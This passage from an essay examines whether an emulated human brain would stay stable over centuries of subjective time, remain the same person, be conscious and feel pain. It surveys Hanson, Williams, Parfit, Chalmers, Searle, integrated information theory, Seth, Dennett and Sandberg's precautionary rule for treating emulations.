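Hanson expects a slower decline, even in emulations that have company. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he recalls guessing in *The Age of Em* that emulations would become fragile with experience, so that fresh scans of young people would have to replace them after a few subjective centuries. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, explains that an emulation too inflexible to earn the cost of its hardware would face erasure.

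The guess rests on Hanson's general claim in *Why Does Software Rot?* that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He divides a system into content, which is easy to add or change, and architecture, which everything else depends on. A billing program can easily take on new customers, but if its programmers allowed only two digits for the year, changing to four means altering every part that reads a date. Changing the architecture gets harder as the system gains content.

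As evidence, Hanson notes that people gradually rely less on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and more on crystallised intelligence, which uses what they already know. He sees the same pattern in old software, firms, legal systems and species that specialise. The one clear exception he allows is some generalist species, which have kept adapting for a very long time. He suspects that this comes with large evolutionary disadvantages.

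The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, answered with the example of Linux. Its first version ran on one type of personal computer. More than 14,000 programmers have since contributed to over 20 million lines of code, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was at first. He credits its modular design, which lets programmers replace one part without disturbing the rest. He argues that brains are modular too, since a stroke can take away one ability and leave others intact. Hanson replied that systems like Linux last because their core architecture suits a stable problem, and that people usually have to start again when the problem changes enough.

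Linux also has an advantage over an emulated brain because programmers can read its code. Someone on a mailing list suggested that an emulation could protect its important memories and clear out the clutter. Hanson, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, called this wishful thinking, since nothing shows that brains are more modular than most software. He seems right if the builders have copied a brain without understanding it.

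Hanson's evidence from humans is weaker, because everyone who has lived for 70 years also has a 70-year-old body. In *Can you think of exceptions?*, a discussion of his post, one reader pointed out that brains improve for decades while taking on one task after another, and that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, though nobody attributes that to their architecture. Another reader cited the observation that outdated scientific theories disappear only when their supporters die, which biological ageing doesn't easily explain. But established scientists may also keep defending old theories because they have invested their careers in them.

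Studies of workers don't settle Hanson's concern either, which is whether people could still learn a very different job as they age. *Cognitive Aging Not a Barrier to Working Longer*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that pooled studies find practically no correlation between age and productivity. Experience makes up for declining fluid intelligence, as with a pharmacist who already knows the drugs. This shows only that people can stay good at a job they have learned.

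Even Lemire (2015) accepts part of the argument. A few months after defending Linux, he wrote in *The courage to face what we do not understand* that people become less open to new experiences as they learn more, whatever happens to their bodies. He partly blamed economics, since someone who has spent years on one skill earns more by sticking to it.

Researchers could run the missing test on an emulation by switching off cell ageing, running the person for 60 subjective years, and checking whether they still learned an unfamiliar subject as quickly as at the start. At 1,000 times human speed, that would take about 22 days. Until someone does this, Hanson's estimate of a few centuries is a guess, and there is no good evidence for a longer or shorter figure.

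### Would it want to go on?

A mind could stay flexible and still lose interest. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become tedious even for someone in perfect health. His example was Elina Makropulos, from a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

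Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires. Someone may want food because they expect to be alive tomorrow, but a desire to finish a symphony or raise a child gives them a reason to be alive tomorrow. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. I have reason to want a future life only if the person living it is me, and if it offers something I care about now.
2. If my character stays the same, I will eventually have done everything that a person like me could care about, and life will become tedious.
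3. If my character changes enough to give me new things to care about, the later life will no longer answer to anything I want now.
4. An endless life must therefore become either tedious or no longer mine in the way that matters to me.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects the second step. He agrees that some pleasures may not be worth repeating. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can may have no wish to climb it again. But people return to good food, sex, music and prayer throughout their lives. Any of these would become tiresome if someone did nothing else, but a life that mixed them and left time between repeats might never become boring.

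The podcast Mortality Matters extends Fischer's point by arguing that repetition can't use up the value of something that is good in itself. That may be true of a piece of music, but a listener can still stop enjoying it. A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, that a few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

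An emulated mind that ran for a thousand years, rather than forever, might finish its work before either problem arose. Forgetting would also help, since a novel it had read two centuries earlier might seem almost new. But Fischer's reply helps less with an emulated scholar than with an ordinary immortal, because meals and music could make the scholar's life worth living without giving it any reason to keep studying law or chemistry. To keep studying, it would need to find discovery a repeatable pleasure too. It couldn't prove the same theorem for the first time twice, but there would be new ones to prove. Some people stay curious into their nineties, and the owners could try to choose one of them to emulate, but they couldn't tell in advance whether that person's curiosity would last ten times as long.

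### How much would its personality change?

Williams's third step assumes that character can change a great deal, and long-run studies suggest that it does. In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 fourteen-year-olds on six traits, including self-confidence and perseverance. Mathew Harris and colleagues traced 174 of them at age 77 and collected new ratings from them and from people who knew them. The early and late ratings were not significantly correlated for any trait. After adjusting for the different raters, the researchers found some stability in how steady people's moods were. The study probably overstates the change, because the sample was small and teachers may judge people differently than friends and relatives do.

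A larger American study by Rodica Damian and colleagues followed 1,795 people for 50 years, starting in high school. The average correlation between their teenage and later scores on a trait was roughly 0.3, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same rank and 0 would mean teenage scores did not help predict later ones.

Personality also becomes steadier with age. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies and found that the correlation between people's trait scores about seven years apart rose from 0.54 in the college years to 0.74 after 50. If the change in each seven-year period were independent of the last, 0.74 would fall to about 0.1 after 50 years. The American study found more stability than that, even though it started with teenagers, so part of personality seems to last.

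We don't know what maintains that core, or whether it would last for centuries. Twin studies suggest that genes help, but genes would keep influencing an emulated brain only if the builders modelled how they act in adult cells. Families, jobs and old friends may also keep people much as they are. An emulated woman running at 1,000 times normal speed could live another 300 years while her parents outside aged less than four months, and she would probably have little left in common with them.

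### Small errors in the model

An emulation could also change because its builders made a small mistake. Suppose the mistake shifts one setting, such as how strongly neurons respond to dopamine, by 0.001% every subjective day. If the shifts are as likely to go up as down, they mostly cancel, and the typical total after n days is 0.001% × √n. If they always go the same way, the total is 0.001% × n.

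| Subjective time | Shifts in random directions | Shifts in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 100 years | 0.2% | 37% |
| 1,000 years | 0.6% | 365% |

Living brains have feedback that corrects many such shifts, and an accurate emulation would have it too. But the emulated feedback could be set to slightly the wrong level. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce delusions and hallucinations, so a model that slowly exaggerated dopamine's effects might make a healthy person psychotic. Other errors might produce depression, seizures or a gradual loss of interest in other people.

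An emulation error that caused seizures would be obvious, but one that made the person a little more suspicious each decade would be much harder to detect, because healthy people change by that much anyway. The emulation couldn't be checked against the original person, since scanning would have destroyed their brain. Even if they were alive, their life would have taken a different course.

Copies would help somewhat. If the owners ran 100 copies through different experiences and all of them became suspicious, the model would be a likelier cause than anything that had happened to them. But the copies share one person's temperament, and that person might have become suspicious anyway. A better test would run the same person on models built at different levels of detail. If only the simpler model produced the change, its simplifications probably caused it. The owners could also compare the copies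 with the way living people age, but after the first 60 years or so, no healthy person would be old enough for the comparison.

### Returning to a saved state

Owners can store an emulation and restore it later, as *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) notes, so a breakdown need not be permanent. If the chance of a serious and lasting breakdown were 1% in each subjective year, a mind without saved states would have a 37% chance of getting through a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through a thousand years. If its owners saved it every year and noticed each breakdown at once, it would break down about ten times in a thousand years and lose at most about ten years of learning.

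Slow changes would waste much more time. If the owners took 30 years to recognise each breakdown, they would have to restore a copy from 30 years earlier, and would lose three centuries over ten breakdowns. They also might not know how far back to go, since there may be no clear date on which a person became paranoid. And if the cause lay in the model, the restored mind would drift in the same direction again.

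Frequent resets would keep the person stable but, like starting each day from a rested copy, would stop them from learning much. Hanson's plan to replace old emulations with fresh scans is the most extreme version, because the new mind would start without anything the old one had learned. A mind meant to become superhuman through centuries of study has to keep changing, so its owners would have to accept some risk of it changing for the worse.

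A young saved copy of the person could assess the old mind. The copy would know better than anyone else how that person used to think, and might notice cruelty or confusion. But it would also find 300 years of ordinary change strange, and it would not know enough to judge whether the old mind's most unusual ideas were mad or correct.

### Would it be the same person?

Some philosophers would say that the original person never became an emulation. On biological theories of identity, a person survives only if their brain or body does. Psychological theories require only the right kind of continuity in memories and other mental states. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers leans towards the psychological view but is not sure of it. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological theory and 17% a biological one.

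If a psychological theory of identity is right, the person could survive a lot of change. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives having their whole cognitive system replaced one component at a time, if there is enough psychological continuity at every stage. By the same reasoning, an emulated mind could remain the same person for a thousand years, provided it never changed too much at once.

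Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or still holding an old intention, from a chain of overlapping connections. A mind aged 1,000 might remember being 900, and at 900 have remembered being 800, but remember nothing from its first century. The chain would be unbroken, but hardly any direct connections to the original person would remain. Parfit thought these relations, which come in degrees, matter more than whether the two are strictly the same person. On that view, the original person would largely survive for the first few decades, but only to a very small degree by age 1,000.

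This need not reduce the value of the research, since a proof is equally valid whoever finds it. It matters more to a person deciding whether to become an emulation in the hope of living for a thousand years, and to anyone relying on that person's character. Owners who chose someone for their honesty would have to check every few decades that the emulation was still honest.

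## Would it be conscious?

A person's memory, boredom and honesty show in what they do, but whether an emulated mind would feel anything is a separate question. Philosophers call the capacity to feel "phenomenal consciousness", and usually define it with a phrase from Thomas Nagel, who wrote that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, contrasts consciousness with intelligence, which concerns what a system can do.

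The argument that an emulation could study at a superhuman level requires only that it be intelligent, whether or not it is conscious. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour when he argues that superintelligence is possible, so doubts about a machine's inner life don't affect his conclusion. An emulated mathematician who felt nothing could still prove a theorem, and other people could check the proof.

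But some reasons to doubt that an emulation would be conscious are also reasons to doubt that it would behave like the original person. Seth suggests that some forms of intelligence may depend on properties that only living tissue has. If he is right, an emulation might be a worse mathematician than the original person, whether or not it felt anything. Consciousness itself matters more to people who hope to live on as emulations, and to owners deciding whether they may pause, copy or delete one.

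### Why asking it settles nothing

If someone asked a faithful emulation whether it was conscious, it would say yes with as much conviction as the original person. The person's answer comes from a chain of neural events that runs from the ears to the muscles of speech, and the emulation reproduces that chain.

Evidence supports a claim only if we would expect it more when the claim is true than when it is false. Let C mean that the emulation is conscious and Y that it says yes. Then

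P(C | Y) / P(not C | Y) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(Y | C) / P(Y | not C)]

For a faithful copy, P(Y | C) and P(Y | not C) are both close to 1, so the last fraction is about 1 and a "yes" barely changes the odds. A "no" would be more surprising, but it would suggest a fault in the model, since the original person wouldn't have said it.

The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky gave more weight to an emulation's claim to be conscious. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2014) reports that Minsky asked why we should think the emulation was lying. But the emulation could be sincere and wrong. Özkural points out that experience might accompany the brain's electrical signals without being the same thing, in which case copying the signals might reproduce the claim without the experience.

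Measuring the emulated brain wouldn't show whether it is conscious either. Doctors can estimate whether an unresponsive patient is conscious by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and recording how complex the electrical response is. An accurate emulation would produce the same response as the original brain, for the same reason that it would give the same answer.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

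The best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious starts with a living brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one after another. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers then supposes that the finished silicon brain feels nothing, and looks at what would have to happen on the way:

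1. The person has vivid experiences at the start and, by assumption, none at the end.
2. Experience must therefore either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.
3. If it vanished at a single replacement, one neuron would make the difference between a rich conscious life and nothing. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
4. If it faded, someone halfway through might see dull pink where he used to see bright red. He would still say, and believe, that he saw bright red. He would be rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
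5. Both possibilities are very implausible, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia, and Chalmers calls the possibility in step 4 "fading qualia". His "dancing qualia" argument is meant to show that the silicon brain would also have the same kind of experiences as the original. Suppose it saw blue where the person saw red. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so somewhere in the series there must be two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in the first of these brains as a backup, with a switch to change between the two versions. Each flip would change the colour the person experienced when looking at an apple, yet the person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same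 signals either way.

Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* that the dancing argument equivocates.

Some critics, including the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, reject the set-up because they doubt that a chip could ever do exactly what a neuron does. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by drifting through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Seth adds that some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, and a chip has no metabolism.

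Chalmers replies that he claims only that something is conscious if it has exactly the same functional organisation as a conscious brain. An emulation also avoids part of the problem because its parts don't have to work with living tissue. Its builders could simulate the gas and the metabolism along with the neurons, though this would take much more arithmetic. But if they left out something that affected how the brain worked, Chalmers's argument would not apply to the emulation.

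Mogensen rejects the choice in step 2. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain and has to occur in neural tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity, just as no exact number of grains separates a heap of sand from a few grains. Partway through, there would be no definite answer to whether the person was conscious. He would never see dull pink, and no single neuron's replacement would switch his experience off. This view implies that there may be no fact about whether someone is feeling anything, which many people find hard to believe. Seth, who also doubts Chalmers's argument, assumes that there is always such a fact.

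Other critics accept that experience might fade but deny that this would be absurd. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, we should expect replacing neurons to change a person's experience, and the person needn't notice. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who notices he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers asks where those horrified thoughts could occur, since the remaining neurons are behaving exactly as before.

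Step 4 also raises the problem of self-report again, because someone who distrusts what an all-silicon brain says about its experience has little reason to trust what a half-silicon brain says.

Even if the argument works, it directly covers only a brain with a separate chip for every neuron. A computer running an emulation shares each processor among many neurons. Chalmers extends the argument to shared processors by imagining tiny workers in place of the chips. The workers gradually take over each other's jobs, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one worker does everything. He thinks the experience would survive if the causal organisation did. This extension matters more for an emulation on an ordinary computer than the replacement of neurons by chips, but it conflicts with some theories of consciousness.

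| View | Ordinary computer running an accurate emulation | Silicon brain with one circuit per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if the emulation is detailed enough | Conscious |
| Searle's view | Running the program is not enough | Conscious only if the circuits have the brain's power to cause experience |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness, whatever the program | Could be as conscious as a person |
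| Seth's biological view | Probably not conscious | Probably not conscious, unless it is in some sense alive |

### Simulated storms and simulated brains

In Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering written questions in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols, which is all a computer does, can't produce understanding. He thought the same would hold if the program copied the brain neuron by neuron. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and in his view a simulated brain likewise models the causes of consciousness without having them. To be conscious, he thought, a machine would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers. He didn't claim that only neurons could have those powers, but he never identified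 them precisely enough for anyone to test a machine for them.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects on other mental states, and the behaviour it leads to. They answer that simulating some things does produce the real thing. Chalmers observes that a simulated storm isn't wet but a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts interact. The storm example can't establish which of these consciousness is like, but if consciousness also depends only on how the parts interact, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain is conscious.

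*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) makes the functionalist answer more exact by distinguishing simulating, implementing and realising a computation. A machine merely simulates a brain if an observer can interpret its states as standing for the brain's. It implements the brain's computation if its physical states follow the right transitions for all possible inputs, not just in one recorded run. It realises the computation if those states are also real differences within the machine that affect how it responds when disturbed. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on realising the computation, calling something a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness, and a critic has to name the structure that is missing.

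Kanai and Ma don't consider matching behaviour enough. A vast table listing what a person would do after every possible history of inputs would answer every question as the person would, though nothing inside it would resemble thinking. Kanai and Ma previously defined a system's states only by their future inputs and outputs, which made the table equivalent to a brain. They now also compare what happens when someone interferes with the internal parts. An emulation should do well on that comparison, at least within the program. If a technician silenced one simulated neuron, the others would respond as real neurons do.

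### Is consciousness in the hardware?

The psychiatrist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a structure of causes that an ordinary computer lacks. The neuroscientist Christof Koch is a prominent supporter. Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much more a system's state limits its possible past and future states when the system is whole than when it is cut into its least dependent pieces. A chain of parts with no feedback has a Φ of zero, so under the theory it feels nothing, however cleverly it behaves.

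According to integrated information theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on its physical parts, not the simulated ones. In a brain, each neuron acts directly on thousands of others and receives signals back. In an ordinary computer, the simulated neurons are numbers in memory, which a processor fetches and changes a few at a time, and each transistor interacts with only a few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that such a computer would probably break down into many small parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch accept that this holds even for a flawless simulation of a human brain, according to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 analysis by Findlay and colleagues in which a computer perfectly reproduces what another logical system does, yet the theory does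 not assign the two the same experience.

The theory doesn't require living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain could be conscious in the way we are if its physical causes were arranged much like a natural brain's. Analogue chips such as BrainScaleS-2, which have a physical circuit for each neuron, come closer to that arrangement than a supercomputer does. If the theory is right, moving an emulation from a supercomputer to a huge array of brain-like chips might give experience to a mind that had none. The emulation would behave the same before and after the move, so it would report no difference.

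That makes the theory hard to test. It is mathematically possible to replace a network that has feedback with a larger one that has none and gives the same outputs over any fixed period. According to the theory, the first could be conscious and the second could not, but no question would reveal the difference. Supporters accept this because they think consciousness depends on a system's structure rather than its behavior. The theory therefore supplies the missing structure that Kanai and Ma call for, but we can't check in a machine whether it is the right one.

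### Is consciousness part of being alive?

Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on life. In his view, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they fail. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and predicting them helps keep things like temperature and blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well the brain is regulating the body. Even single cells have to maintain themselves, by continually rebuilding their own material. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and its program works the same way on any suitable machine, but Seth argues that we may be unable to separate what a brain does from what it is.

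If so, simulating an emulation's metabolism might not be enough for consciousness, since a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. Seth doesn't claim to have proved this. He also allows that machines more like living things might be conscious, and doesn't insist that life has to be based on carbon.

His account gives a good reason to think human feelings are largely about the body, but a weaker reason to think the body has to be physically real. An emulation with a simulated body would also predict its heartbeat and act to keep its blood pressure steady. A functionalist can therefore accept much of the account and still expect the emulation to feel something.

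Published replies make similar points. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, regards Seth's view as indispensable to a balanced science of consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered material and surprising abilities in very simple systems. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* objects that biological theorists often don't make clear which property computers lack and why it matters.

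### What experiments and surveys have found

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* the largest direct test of two theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory. The second holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral laboratories ran the tests.

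The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners that track blood flow, magnetic sensors, or electrodes already implanted to treat epilepsy. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

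The results didn't fully support either theory. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation that integrated information theory predicted there. The front carried information about what kind of image people saw, but less about details such as which way a face was turned. The predicted second burst of activity was mostly absent.

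Even a clear win for one theory wouldn't have shown whether an emulation would be conscious. Every participant was a living human, so the experiment could measure where and when brain activity occurs, but it couldn't test whether the brain's material matters. Someone could accept that the back of the cortex produces experience and still disagree with Tononi about computers. Workspace theory is usually taken to support the possibility of conscious machines, and Stanislas Dehaene, one of its leading developers, sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain architecture wouldn't be conscious. The experiment didn't test that further claim.

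Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says we have no theory good enough to make us trust a measure of consciousness. She adds that even a measure that worked in people might not work in machines.

Professional philosophers disagree about related questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future artificial intelligence systems will be conscious. On replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 27% thought the person would survive and 54% thought the person would die. Neither question was about whether an emulation would have experiences. Someone who thinks the original person would die can still believe that the emulation would be a different, conscious person.

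### Pausing, slowing and splitting the program

If consciousness depends on computation, the speed of the hardware shouldn't affect whether there is any experience. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, notes that only the order of steps matters in an algorithm. The computation would be the same whether a microsecond or a million years passed between two steps. Each second would seem normal to the emulation, however slowly it ran. If its owners paused it in the middle of a word for a century, it would experience nothing during the pause and then finish the word. It would learn about the pause only from the outside world.

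Seth regards this as a reason to doubt that consciousness is computation. Living things exist in continuous time because they have to keep resisting decay, and experience seems to flow rather than jump from one state to the next. But Mogensen cites evidence that experience may consist of separate frames, and explains that we wouldn't notice the gaps between them because we wouldn't be conscious during them.

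Even when an emulation runs normally, its computation is full of pauses. If a processor core updates 100,000 neurons in turn, as the K computer's cores did, each neuron's state sits unchanged in memory more than 99.99% of the time. If interruptions prevented experience, an emulation on shared processors would never experience anything, even if nobody paused it.

Owners could also save the emulation's state at the start of each subjective hour, then rerun the hours from those states on different machines and in a different order. On a functionalist view, three o'clock would still feel as though it followed two o'clock, because the saved state would include the memory of two o'clock. But if a machine only displayed the recorded states, no state would cause the next, so by Kanai and Ma's definition the machine would no longer be implementing the computation.

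Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a time scale, the interval over which a physical system has the most integrated information. Its supporters expect this to be roughly a tenth of a second in a brain. In an ordinary computer, the interval would depend on the circuits, so running the emulation a thousand times faster wouldn't make it conscious. A brain-like analogue machine that worked a thousand times faster than neurons might have conscious moments a thousand times shorter. Hardware would also matter under theories that locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field, because a computer's own field is very different from the one it simulates.

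### Running the same mind twice, or part of it

Suppose two computers run the same emulation in step, with identical inputs. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) assumes that the right program would be conscious and argues that the two runs would produce two experiences, not one. If they produced only one, whether your brain produced any experience tonight could depend on whether a matching brain had already existed in some distant galaxy.

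The question matters in practice because engineers sometimes run the same computation on two machines to detect faults. If Bostrom is right, owners who did this with an emulation would double the experience without getting any more work done. But the result would depend on how they connected the machines. If they duplicated every component but merged the signals after each elementary operation, they would duplicate only operations far too simple to produce experience. If the signals stayed separate for longer and across more of the emulated brain, fragments of a second experience would appear, and eventually there would be two complete streams.

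The same reasoning applies to simulating only part of a brain. A simulated visual cortex would produce whatever experience its computation could support on its own, which might be none. Nobody knows how much of a brain would have to be simulated to produce any experience.

Bostrom also considers a computer whose components give the right output only with a certain probability. By luck, it might still go through the same states as a reliable machine. If the components were almost perfect, the program would clearly have run, but if their outputs were completely random, it would not have run at all, even if the states matched. He sees no sensible place to draw a sharp line between these cases, so he concludes that a machine might produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one. It would feel the same as a whole experience, but there would be less of it, just as there is less of an experience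 when one brain has it than when two do.

This gives Bostrom another reply to the fading qualia argument. If replacing neurons reduced only the amount of experience, red would stay as bright as ever, and the person would have no change to notice. He adds that this reply removes one argument that silicon brains would be conscious but doesn't show that they wouldn't be. Mogensen objects that if the quality never changes, either the silicon brain is conscious or experience disappears suddenly at the last step. Bostrom could answer that an amount can shrink smoothly to zero, but he would then need to say why swapping a neuron for an equally reliable chip should reduce it. His own examples involve splitting a computer or making its parts less reliable, neither of which happens in a perfect replacement.

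Owners might also run the same day repeatedly on one machine, each time from the same saved state and with the same inputs. The emulated person would be unable to tell how many times the day had already been run. By Bostrom's reasoning, each run would be a new experience. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether living one good life many times, in sequence or in parallel, would be worth many times as much as living it once, or about the same.

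## Could it feel pain, and would running faster multiply it?

An emulated mind with no experiences couldn't suffer, even if it complained convincingly. If it were conscious, whether it could feel pain would depend on how much of pain happens in the brain, because an emulation might have no body, or only a simulated one.

### From injury to suffering

Pain usually begins with nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Heat, pressure or chemicals from damaged cells trigger nerve endings called nociceptors, and two kinds of fibre carry their signals to the spinal cord. Fast A-delta fibres bring a sharp pain, and slow C fibres bring the ache that follows. Cells in the spinal cord can pass the signals on or weaken them, which is probably why rubbing a bumped elbow helps.

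None of this is yet a feeling, since C fibres still respond to the surgeon's knife when a patient is under general anaesthetic. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain* (1978) describes two routes the signals take next. One passes through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to parts of the cortex that identify where the pain is and what it is like. The other goes to older regions that control emotion and arousal, which seem to produce most of the unpleasantness.

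The anatomy is more complicated, but later experiments support the division. In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant hot water felt to volunteers without changing how intense it felt. Activity changed with the unpleasantness in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion, but not in the area that registers touch.

Injury, sensation and unpleasantness can also occur separately outside the laboratory.

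| Condition | Injury where it hurts | Person feels pain | Person minds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phantom-limb pain | No, the limb is gone | Yes | Yes |
| Burned hand with pain asymbolia | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Burned hand with congenital insensitivity | Yes | No | No |

A stroke that damages the thalamus can leave someone with burning pain in a healthy arm, which suggests that the brain can produce pain by itself. Phantom limb pain is weaker evidence. Most people who lose a limb later feel pain in the missing part, but the cut nerves may still be sending signals. In 2014, Apostol Vaso and colleagues temporarily relieved phantom pain by numbing nerves close to the spine.

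Pain asymbolia usually follows damage to the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temple. People with this condition can say that a pinprick hurts, but they may smile at it and not pull away. People with congenital insensitivity to pain never feel it. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues traced one form, in three families from Pakistan, to a faulty gene for a channel that pain-sensing neurons need to fire.

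An emulation of the brain alone would lack the spinal cord and the nerves that detect injury, but it would have the thalamus, the cortex and the regions involved in emotion. If its builders sent it the signals that an injured hand would send, it should feel as if its hand hurt. Withholding those signals might not prevent pain, because around half of people with spinal cord injuries develop lasting nerve pain, often in parts of the body they can't otherwise feel. Nobody knows how a brain would react to losing every signal from its body at once.

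Sending an emulated brain wrong signals could be worse than sending none. Cells in the brainstem monitor carbon dioxide, and a rise makes people feel they are suffocating. If the builders set the simulated carbon dioxide level too high, a mind with no lungs could feel short of breath for as long as it ran. Faults in the simulated cortex, the brain's outer layer, may be less likely to cause pain. Dennett notes that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed cortex of conscious patients and produced a wide variety of effects but almost no pain.

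### Dennett's argument about the concept of pain

Dennett, who reprinted his paper in *Brainstorms* (1981), didn't argue that silicon is the wrong material for pain. He argued that our concept of pain is inconsistent, so nothing could satisfy all of it:

1. We assume that anyone who believes they are in pain really is in pain.
2. We also assume that pain is always awful.
3. It follows that anyone who believes they are in pain is undergoing something awful.
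4. But some patients on morphine, and some who have had lobotomies, sincerely report intense pain and say they don't mind it.
5. The two assumptions therefore can't both be true, though our ordinary concept includes both.
6. No theory of pain can be true to an inconsistent concept, so no engineer could build a machine that fits the true theory.

The same reasoning would show that humans never feel pain, which Dennett called outrageous. He avoided that result by requiring any acceptable theory to count normal humans, but not necessarily robots, as feeling pain. He recommended giving up both assumptions and using "pain" to mean whatever brain states scientists discover normally cause pain's usual effects. A robot could then feel pain if it had those states, and Dennett believed thoughtful people would not kick such a robot.

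One objection is that pain can exist even if our concept of it is muddled. People boiled water for thousands of years before anyone clearly distinguished heat from temperature. Another objection is that we don't need the whole concept to address the ethical question. If morphine can remove the awfulness of pain but leave the sensation, we can ask separately whether a machine undergoes anything it finds awful, and Dennett's contradiction doesn't affect that question.

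An emulation also differs from the robot Dennett discusses, whose designer needs a theory of pain to decide what to build. An emulation's builders would copy a brain that already feels pain, and they wouldn't need to know which of its states are painful. If the copy is detailed enough, it will include a counterpart of whatever pain turns out to be.

Dennett's remarks support this. He thought a manufactured biochemical duplicate of a person would presumably feel pain, and he saw no good reason why a duplicate made of other materials would not. But he added that our idea of pain is closely linked to soft flesh and the prospect of death. An emulated person might have neither, but would still remember having a body that could be injured.

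### Sandberg's precautionary rule

Researchers would have to decide how to treat emulations long before philosophers agreed on a theory of pain. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with living ones. His rule, quoted by BioEdge, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Keeping an emulated zebrafish awake for weeks would therefore need as good a justification as keeping a living one awake that long.

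Researchers who follow the rule lose some time and a few experiments if the emulation feels nothing, but if they ignore it and the emulation does feel, they could cause a great deal of suffering without noticing. For an emulated human, the rule would forbid anything an ethics committee would forbid with a living volunteer.

Sandberg would let the research continue but suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo. In an article carried by MacSurfer, he says these might work far better than real ones. Morphine reaches the whole body, so it slows breathing and causes constipation as well as relieving pain. Software could change only the cells the researchers chose, though they would have to know which ones to choose.

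### Could the owners switch pain off?

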